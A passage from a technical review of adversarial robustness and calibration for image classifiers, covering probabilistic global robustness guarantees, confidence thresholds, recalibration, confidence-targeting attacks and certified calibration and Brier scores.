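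The method draws a random sample and records two numbers for each input, the classifier's confidence and the distance to a changed decision. When these are plotted, the counterexamples for any given $\delta$ and $\kappa$ fill a rectangular corner where distance is small and confidence is high. A large enough sample is very probably an $\varepsilon$-net, meaning that it contains a point from every such corner whose probability is at least $\varepsilon$. Any corner without a sampled point then has a probability below $\varepsilon$.

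The corners have a simple shape, so the required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or network parameters. If $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the sample is not an $\varepsilon$-net, a sample of size $s$ is enough when

$$s \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon \ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\bigl(1-e^{-s\varepsilon/8}\bigr)\right).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.005$, this gives 989,534 inputs. About 53,000 would be enough to check a single pair of $\delta$ and $\kappa$ chosen in advance. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so a tester can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

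The same sample shows how high the threshold can go. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the formula of Blohm and colleagues selects the confidence that about 1.3% of the sampled inputs exceed. The extra 0.3 points allow for chance. Call this value $\kappa_{\max}$. The theorem then states that, with probability at least $1 - 2\beta$, the following holds for every $\delta$ and every $\kappa \le \kappa_{\max}$: if the sample contains no counterexample,

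$$\Pr\bigl(d(X) < \delta \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\bigr) < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

The division by $p_{\min}$ follows from the definition of conditional probability. If fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs are counterexamples and the classifier makes confident predictions on at least 1 in 100 inputs, then fewer than 1 in 100 of its confident predictions are on counterexamples.

Blohm and colleagues tested this on 40 classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photos, with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. To measure distances with a PGD attack, they used the 989,534 inputs above, and the guarantee allowed up to 1% of confident inputs to be fragile. A verifier takes longer for each input, so they sampled only 31,635 inputs for it and allowed up to 5%. The slowest runs took about five hours, on networks far too large for the global proofs of Athavale and colleagues.

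Blohm and colleagues then checked the guarantees on 10,000 test images that neither the training nor the sampling had used. The results agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs. They suspect that a mismatch between the sampled and test images caused many of the 19 failures. Without the two groups of runs where they saw signs of this, they count 5 failures in 180, or 2.8%, which they call close to the permitted 1%. But they chose these groups after seeing the results, and the failure rate over all runs is 8.3%.

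The two ways of measuring distance also support different claims, because a weak attack can overstate the distance and a verifier cannot.

### Coverage on the running example

A minimum of 1% rules out the running example when its scores are divided by ten, but not when they are divided by five, because 31% of inputs still exceed a confidence of 0.75. Raising the minimum to 50% rules out that case too. It still does not rule out the mild case, division by 1.5, which lowers the share of inputs above the threshold only from 86% to 79%.

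Those 79% of inputs do withstand perturbations of up to 0.2, so this pass is informative. But the threshold is misleading, because predictions with a stated confidence of 0.75 are now right 84% of the time.

### What is lost by sampling from a distribution

A guarantee about random inputs allows exceptions, and an attacker can search for them. A region that contains only one in a million ordinary inputs may still be easy to find this way. Global robustness was originally attractive because it covers inputs nobody has seen, but the probabilistic version covers them only if they come from the sampled distribution.

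That distribution is also hard to obtain. Blohm and colleagues sampled held-out images and added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/256. For CIFAR-10, this gives about 100 noisy copies of each of 10,000 photos, so the sample has much less variety than a million separate photos would.

They prove a version of the theorem for a mismatch between the sampled and real distributions. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. The limit on the share of fragile inputs then becomes

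$$\frac{\varepsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, a mismatch of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a mismatch of 0.005 raises it above 100%. The actual mismatch $\Lambda$ is essentially 1, because stored photos use only 256 brightness levels and photos with continuous noise almost never fall exactly on them. The theorem therefore covers only the noisy copies, and the evidence for ordinary photos comes from the check on test images.

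*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also defines global robustness over a distribution and discusses how to choose it. Sampling uniformly from all possible images would produce mostly meaningless ones. In the running example, sampling uniformly between −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1 would reduce the share of inputs within 0.2 of the boundary from 20% to 2%, without changing the classifier. Li and colleagues propose sampling from a probabilistic program, which makes a series of random choices to build realistic new examples of a chosen class. How much the guarantee tells us about real inputs then depends on how closely the program's examples resemble them.

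Li and colleagues' definition uses no confidence threshold. It measures the probability that some small perturbation changes the predicted class, which is 20% for the running example however its scores are scaled. A constant classifier would get a perfect 0% on this measure. Li and colleagues also describe a version that requires the predicted class to be correct. A constant classifier fails that version on half the inputs when two classes are equally common.

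### Setting the threshold by a quantile

A tester can also fix the share of predictions that must count as confident and let the classifier's own outputs determine the threshold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, choose the threshold $\tau$ that keeps 99% of the correctly classified, unperturbed images in a held-out set. The classifier rejects everything below $\tau$. They then measure the error under attack among inputs that can get past the threshold:

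$$\frac{\text{inputs with a perturbed version that is wrong and has confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{inputs with any perturbed version that has confidence} \ge \tau}$$

The perturbed versions include the original input. In the running example, this rule sets $\tau$ at 0.535, which accepts every input with $|x|$ above 0.018. Dividing the scores by ten lowers $\tau$ to 0.504, but the rule still accepts the same inputs. With perturbations of up to 0.2, the error is 20.8% in both cases.

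The threshold definition can also use a quantile. If it must cover the most confident 86% of inputs, the original classifier and all its rescaled copies fail at 0.2, because that group includes the input 0.15. If it must cover only the most confident 79%, they all pass. The tester therefore needs to choose the percentage before seeing the results.

This protection is complete only for two classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example in which one input has scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. Dividing the scores by three changes the confidences to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order, so a quantile threshold could accept the second input while rejecting the first. The division therefore moves the second input ahead even though its top two classes are nearly tied,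 with a margin only a tenth of the first's.

It is less clear how often this matters. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* predicts that it will affect very few inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) finds that rescaling the scores visibly changes the rejection results in a four-class problem, and warns that a developer could use this to claim better performance. Ranking predictions by margin instead of confidence avoids the problem, because rescaling never changes the order of the margins.

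### Training for low confidence on perturbed inputs

Stutz and colleagues deliberately lower a network's confidence, but only away from the data. They object that ordinary adversarial training requires high confidence on perturbed images, even though a network cannot sensibly be highly confident everywhere in the input space. For example, some images between a 2 and a 7 are neither digit, so low confidence is more reasonable there.

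Requiring high confidence around every training example can also produce contradictory training targets. Suppose the inputs 0 and $\epsilon$ belong to different classes and training allows perturbations of up to $\epsilon$. Adversarial training then trains the classifier to predict both classes at both points. Stutz and colleagues prove that, at best, adversarial training misclassifies every example of the rarer class, while their method can classify both points correctly.

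Their method trains on equal numbers of unperturbed and attacked images. For an attacked image, the target is a mixture of the right label, with weight $\lambda$, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight $1-\lambda$. The weight depends on the size of the perturbation $\Delta x$:

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\Delta x\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target probability for the right class falls steeply as the perturbation grows, from 1 for an unperturbed image to 0.41 at a tenth of the largest perturbation and 0.10 at the largest.

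The table compares this method with adversarial training on the same mix of images, for photos of house numbers and for CIFAR-10. The first row gives ordinary error without rejection, the next three give error under attack with the 99% threshold, and the last gives the share of optimized noise images that the network accepts. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, new method | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, new method |
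|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ up to 0.03, as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$ up to 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $\ell_2$ up to 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Noise images accepted | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

The new method is more accurate without an attack and much better against kinds of perturbation not used in its training. Against the attack used in training, it does better on house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10.

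The error rates under attack are uncertain, however. On house numbers, the best single attack run reached an error of 23.6% against the new method, while all 84 runs together reached 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap for their method as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but it also suggests that further attacks would find more errors.

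*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) later found more failures by testing the method against stronger attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel and thresholds that rejected 5% of correctly classified images. The failure rate on house numbers was 54.7%, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with the same kind of rejection. On CIFAR-10 it was 72.3%, compared with 50.0%. On handwritten digits, the method kept a large advantage against perturbations bigger than those in training.

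These rates don't count rejecting a perturbed image as a failure. When the evaluation also counted rejections after perturbations of up to 5% of the maximum size, the method's failure rate rose to 100% on both house numbers and CIFAR-10, while the rates for adversarial training barely changed. Such perturbations change each pixel by at most 0.4/255, less than half of one brightness level, so an attacker could make an invisible change to any photo and force the network to reject it.

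This result is unsurprising given the training target. With ten classes, the target for the correct class drops below 0.6 at about 6% of the largest perturbation, and Stutz and colleagues used a threshold of roughly 0.6 for house numbers. A quantile threshold does not correct for this, because the method lowers confidence more on perturbed images than on unperturbed ones, rather than dividing all scores by the same number.

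Whether the low confidence is a fault depends on what happens when an image is rejected. If a person can easily review the rejected images, the method prevents many confident errors. If rejections stop the system from working, adversarial training is the better choice in this comparison.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* proposes rejecting an input when an attack can change its class within a small distance, however confident the classifier is. Suppose every input is at least $0.75\epsilon$ from the boundary and the classifier rejects anything within $0.25\epsilon$ of it. A perturbation of up to $0.5\epsilon$ then leaves the output unchanged, and only one of size $\epsilon$ or more can make the classifier accept the input and assign it the wrong class. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this rule had a failure rate of 43.3%, whether or not rejections after the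 smallest perturbations counted as failures.

### Recalibrating before the test

The third repair is to apply temperature scaling on held-out data before testing for robustness. In the running example, the best multiplier for scores divided by $c$ is $c$, so recalibration turns every rescaled copy back into the original classifier. The copies with scores divided by 1.5, 5 and 10 then all fail the test at a perturbation of 0.2.

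The multiplier is estimated from held-out inputs, but the estimate does not need to be very precise. In the example, the classifier would pass only if the estimate were at least 31% too low, and the standard error with 1,000 inputs would be about 7%. With 100 inputs it would be about 22%, which would make an accidental pass plausible.

This step has precedents. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that researchers should compare the quality of networks' probabilities only after giving each network its best temperature. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* recommends rescaling scores before every robustness test. In its experiments on film reviews, a word-substitution attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to 20.4%. Enlarging the scores raised accuracy under the same attack to 59.3%, and recalibrating them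 brought it back to 20.5%.

The standard search for a temperature works poorly on shrunken scores. For these scores, accuracy under attack was 25.2% before recalibration and 27.6% after. The researchers then searched for the temperature that made the attack most successful, which lowered accuracy to 20.9%. A tester could also search over the multiplier $1/T$ instead of $T$. The usual loss is convex in $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, whatever the original scale of the scores.

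A single multiplier cannot correct errors that differ between groups of inputs. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces a family of language models for making decisions, reports a calibration error of 0.28% across all subjects combined, but between 1.1% and 4.0% within each subject. In the combined figure, overconfidence in one subject cancelled underconfidence in another. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on one kind of data made the probabilities worse on another. The held-out data must therefore resemble the inputs to which the guarantee will be applied.

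A developer could also exploit this limit. Suppose the running example's scores are changed only where $|x|$ is between 0.13 and 0.2, so that confidence rises from 0.739 to just 0.740 across that range. No decision changes, but every input with confidence above 0.75 is now at least 0.2 from the boundary, so the classifier passes with 80% coverage. Its expected calibration error is only about 0.003. Recalibration would multiply the scores by about 1.02, too little to bring the altered inputs above the threshold. A quantile threshold that covers 86% of inputs does detect the change, because the order of the inputs by confidence is still the same.

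### Calibrated but never confident

Calibration cannot replace a minimum coverage requirement. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the constant classifier with a confidence of 0.5 as a counterexample. When two classes are equally common, this classifier is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration does not change it. It also passes every robustness definition with a confidence threshold above 0.5, because its confidence never reaches the threshold.

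Choosing the classifier with the lowest calibration error can favour one that always predicts the overall frequency of a class. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that this constant prediction gets a lower error on existing calibration measures than honest predictions do. Honest predictions fall into many bins, and each bin adds some random error even when the predictions equal the true probabilities.

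What the constant answer lacks is sharpness. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) defines this for two classes, with labels $Y$ of 0 and 1 and a predicted probability $f(X)$, as

$$\text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]\bigr),$$

which is how much the true frequency of a class varies between inputs that receive different predictions. In the running example it is 0.188, out of a possible 0.25. For the constant answer it is zero.

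Dividing the scores by ten leaves sharpness at 0.188, because inputs that had different probabilities still do. Sharpness therefore does not detect shrunken scores, and calibration does not detect a constant answer, but a classifier that is both calibrated and sharp has to make some predictions with high confidence. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly recommends reporting calibration error together with accuracy and a measure of overall predictive quality, and showing how the confidences are distributed.

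Low coverage can also reflect real uncertainty when the labels are noisy, as may be the case for the German Credit model of Athavale and colleagues. The minimum coverage therefore has to suit the task, and for some tasks no guarantee at that threshold is possible.

### Which checks catch which classifiers

The table shows the repairs applied to the one-sided definition, with perturbations of up to 0.2. The results are worked out from the examples above, not taken from a published test. "Coverage" requires at least half of all inputs to exceed a confidence of 0.75, and "quantile" requires the most confident 86% of inputs to be robust. The last row is a screening test that labels everyone healthy with a confidence of 0.95, when 95% of people are healthy.

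| Classifier | Coverage | Quantile | Recalibration | Recalibration and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Scores divided by 1.5 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Scores divided by 10 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Confidence flattened near the boundary | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Always class A, confidence 0.5 | fails | passes | passes vacuously | fails |
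| Always "healthy", confidence 0.95 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Requiring both recalibration and a minimum coverage stops a classifier from passing by shrinking its scores uniformly or by always answering 0.5. Adding the quantile requirement also stops it from passing by flattening its confidence. The screening test still meets every requirement, because it is calibrated, always confident and impossible to attack. Its sharpness is zero and its accuracy equals the share of the most common class, so a tester also has to check either sharpness or accuracy.

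## Scoring the stated probabilities under attack

Recalibration and coverage requirements concern a classifier's confidence on unperturbed inputs. An attacker can perturb an input to change the confidence without changing the predicted class, even if the class has been proved stable. This harms anyone who acts on the probability itself, such as a lender that sets interest rates by the predicted chance of default.

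### Attacks that leave the class unchanged

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The attack computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the image, then changes each pixel by a small step in the direction that has this effect. If the step would change the predicted class, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy stays exactly the same, so a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

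Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 77.7%. The largest step was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. Under attack, nearly all of the most confident 20% of the classifier's predictions were wrong. The error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The worst possible confidence ranking, with every wrong prediction above every right one, would give about 55.8%.

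The attacker has to know which predictions are wrong, and so needs the true labels or a good substitute, but does not need access to the network itself. The same attack, using gradients from ten other networks, raised the average error of a ResNet-50 classifier from 7.0% to 43.7%.

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 8,000 images from each dataset. They used two attacks that need no labels. One pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and the other makes all the probabilities more equal. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy minus confidence was 9 points without an attack, and pixel changes of up to 8/255 could move it to 22 points or to −6. The attack that lowers confidence can also change the predicted class, so these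 figures do not isolate the effect on confidence.

The two groups disagree about whether adversarial training protects a classifier's confidence. Ledda and colleagues conclude that it does, without any special defence. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant protection. At a step of 0.005, the average error of their adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 reached 57%. But this result comes from a single network, whose training method used adversarial examples mainly to improve ordinary image recognition. At a smaller step of 0.0005, its average error was still lower than the ordinary version's, at 14% compared with 29%.

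In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks that preserve the class on ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by up to 2/255. The worst attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary network from 3.7% to 47.2%, but that of an adversarially trained one only from 9.0% to 13.5%. Adversarial training aimed at robustness therefore seems to give substantial but incomplete protection.

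One of the four attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's calibration error from 9.0% to 0.9%, because the network was underconfident and the attack raised its confidence. A tester who tried only that attack would conclude that the network is better calibrated under attack than without one. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends calibration attacks to other kinds of network, including networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

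### Why stable confidence is not enough

A tester could measure how far an attack can move each classifier's confidence and prefer the classifier whose confidence moves least. Ledda and colleagues do this with entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. They rank networks by the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy that their attacks can produce.

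Shrinking the scores reduces this gap. In the running example, at $x = 0.2$ with perturbations of up to 0.1, the gap is 0.33 for the original classifier and 0.006 after its scores are divided by ten. The published ranking shows a similar effect. The CIFAR-10 network in second place is the most underconfident of the 15, by 39 points, and ranks only 13th in accuracy under attack. The first-place network may rank so high because the attack failed, since Ledda and colleagues consider gradient attacks on it unreliable.

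### Proper scoring rules

A better measure compares the stated probabilities with the true class. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The two most common are the log loss, which is the cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$ used in training, and the Brier score, which squares the difference between stated probability and outcome. If an event has a true probability of $q$ and the classifier states $p$, the expected penalties are

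$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2.$$

Both are lowest at $p = q$, so without an attack, shrinking the scores of a calibrated classifier can only make its penalty worse. To account for an attack, one takes the highest penalty that any permitted perturbation can cause:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta} \bigl(-\ln p_y(x')\bigr)$$

Adversarial training tries to minimize the average of this worst-case log loss over the training examples.

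In the running example at $x = 0.5$, the true class is A and the perturbation is at most 0.1. The attacker does best by moving the input to 0.4. The original classifier then gives A a probability of 0.961, for a log loss of 0.040. Dividing the scores by ten changes the probability to 0.579 and the log loss to 0.546. The attack lowers the probability of A by only about 0.02 in both cases, so the two classifiers are about equally stable here. The shrunken classifier has a higher log loss because its probabilities give little information about which class is right.

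The comparison reverses when the attacker can flip the decision. Suppose the input is 0.05, the true class is still A, and the perturbation can be as large as 0.2. The attacker can move the input to −0.15, where both classifiers predict B. The original gives A a probability of 0.23, for a log loss of 1.46, while the shrunken classifier gives it 0.47, for a log loss of 0.75. The shrunken classifier's decision is just as easy to flip, but its loss is lower because it is less confident in the wrong answer. Its Brier score is also lower, with $(1-p_y)^2$ at 0.28 instead of 0.59.

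The table gives the average log loss over all inputs and labels in the running example, calculated numerically.

| Classifier | No attack | Worst case, perturbation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.205 | 0.499 |
| Scores divided by 2 | 0.252 | 0.448 |
| Scores divided by 10 | 0.530 | 0.598 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Under attack, dividing the scores by ten is still a bad choice, but halving them helps. The best divisor is about 1.8.

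### Whether the score should reward caution

Ledda and colleagues prove that, with two classes, minimizing the worst-case log loss leads to underconfidence. Suppose class A has a true probability of $z$ at some input, the classifier states $\alpha$, and an attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is right by $\beta$. The expected loss is

$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

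which is lowest at $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. If $z$ is 0.98 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best stated probability is 0.884, nearly 10 points too low for an unperturbed input.

The proof treats $\beta$ as fixed, although training can also make a network less sensitive, and the paper presents the result as a guide, not a complete theory. Consistent with the result, 21 of the paper's 23 networks were underconfident without an attack, but the adversarially trained network in the *LiST* comparison was overconfident.

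This caution is reasonable for a user who expects attacks. An input of −0.15 may be genuine, or somebody may have moved it there from 0.05, and the classifier receives the same number in both cases. If many inputs have been moved, a confidence of 0.77 in class B is too high, and a lender who sets prices by it will lose money.

The worst-case score, however, assumes that someone attacks every input. Halving the scores in the example raises the log loss by 0.047 on ordinary inputs and lowers it by 0.051 on attacked ones, so it reduces the overall loss only if at least about half of all inputs are attacked. Larger perturbations make the incentive to shrink scores much stronger. With perturbations of size 0.5, a classifier that always gives a probability of 0.5 has a lower average worst-case loss than the original classifier or any rescaled copy of it, even though half of the original's decisions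 withstand such perturbations.

The worst-case score therefore fails the rescaling test as a measure of how hard the decisions are to change. It instead measures how much a user who relies on the probabilities could lose if every input were attacked. One way to separate the two quantities is to use a certified radius to find the inputs whose class cannot change, and to apply the worst-case score only to those inputs.

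### Certifying the Brier score and the calibration error

Emde and colleagues take this approach. They use randomized smoothing to prove two things about each test image: its class cannot change within a radius $R$, and its confidence, averaged over the noisy copies, stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. If the average confidence is $\bar z$ and the noise level is $\sigma$, the simpler version of these limits is

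$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar z) \pm \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For a confidence of 0.9, a noise level of 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, the limits are 0.783 and 0.963.

The attacker cannot change the predicted class, so the best strategy is to lower the confidence of right predictions to $l$ and raise the confidence of wrong ones to $u$. The certified Brier score is the average of the resulting penalties, which are $(1-l)^2$ for a right prediction and $u^2$ for a wrong one. In the example above, an attack could raise the penalty for a right prediction from 0.01 to 0.047.

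This score covers only images whose class is certified, so a classifier can't improve it by being cautious at fragile inputs. In the running example, with perturbations of up to 0.2, it covers the 80% of inputs with $|x|$ above 0.2. It is 0.055 for the original classifier, 0.078 after halving the classifier's scores and 0.183 after dividing them by ten.

This score needs to be reported together with certified accuracy because it covers fewer images as the radius grows and uses only the confidence in the predicted class. With ten classes, a network that always predicted a wrong class with a confidence just above 0.1 would get an excellent score of about 0.01.

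The calibration error is harder to certify, because a tiny change in confidence can move an image into a different bin. Emde and colleagues therefore search for the combination of confidences and bin assignments that gives the highest calibration error. The result, which they call approximate, is not a guarantee because the search can miss the true maximum.

For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this approximate worst-case calibration error was 10.9% at a radius of 0.05, 49.3% at 0.5 and 56.4% at 1. Further training against attacks on calibration reduced the error at the two larger radii to as little as 41.3% and 47.1%, with similar certified accuracy. Further adversarial training of the usual kind reduced it to 42.7% and 51.7%, so training against calibration attacks made a clear difference only at the largest radius. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1% to 2%.

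### Separate radii for the class and the confidence

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) certify confidence with a threshold instead of a score. They treat "uncertain" as an extra class and compute two radii. Within the first radius, the prediction keeps its class and stays confident. Within the second, it may become uncertain, but it cannot become a confident prediction of another class.

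Suppose that a classifier confidently labels 80% of an image's noisy copies A, is uncertain about 15% and confidently labels 5% B. With a noise level of 0.25, the first radius is 0.23 and the second is 0.41. If shrinking the scores changed these shares to 50%, 49% and 1%, the first radius would fall to 0.003 and the second would rise to 0.58. Däubener and colleagues note that a classifier that is uncertain everywhere has the largest second radius and the smallest first one. Reporting both radii therefore reveals shrunken scores.

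In most of their experiments, the two radii gave similar results. The exception was a network trained with Stutz and colleagues' method, which is designed to lower confidence on perturbed images. At a radius of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 14.0% by the first radius and 24.4% by the second.

### Cost, network size and recent work

These methods handle much larger networks than the global proofs because they examine only inputs close to the test images. Emde and colleagues certified ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet. Däubener and colleagues also certified a vision transformer, a larger type of image classifier, without retraining it.

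Most of the computation goes into running the network on noisy copies of each image. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, so certifying 500 ImageNet images took 50 million runs. The search for the worst calibration error took less than two minutes for 7,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card.

A recent method avoids this sampling. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, limit the calibration error separately for each confidence bin. For bin $k$, their limit is

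$$\text{Cal}_k + \epsilon + L_k R,$$

where $\text{Cal}_k$ is the bin's calibration error without an attack, $\epsilon$ allows for the limited number of images, and $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of the bin's images. Shrinking an accurate network's scores can lower $L_k$, but it raises $\text{Cal}_k$.

The method works on trained networks without changing them. Fillioux and colleagues applied it to vision transformers of three sizes and a ResNet-18 on 11 sets of medical images, with a radius of 0.1. They measure each slope only at the image itself, and the confidence may change faster nearby, so the limit is estimated, not proven. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the validation images, the transformers' calibration error under attack stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of bins. The limits were also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed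 from the observed errors by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, where the largest possible error is 1.

An evaluation can also report the log loss under attacks aimed at the confidence, without certifying anything. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) does this with attacks on entropy and finds that they degrade an adversarially trained model that appears robust to standard attacks.

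All these results describe particular test images, and extending them to new images requires far more data. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needs about 10 million samples to determine a classifier's calibration error to within about 0.02, even without an attacker.
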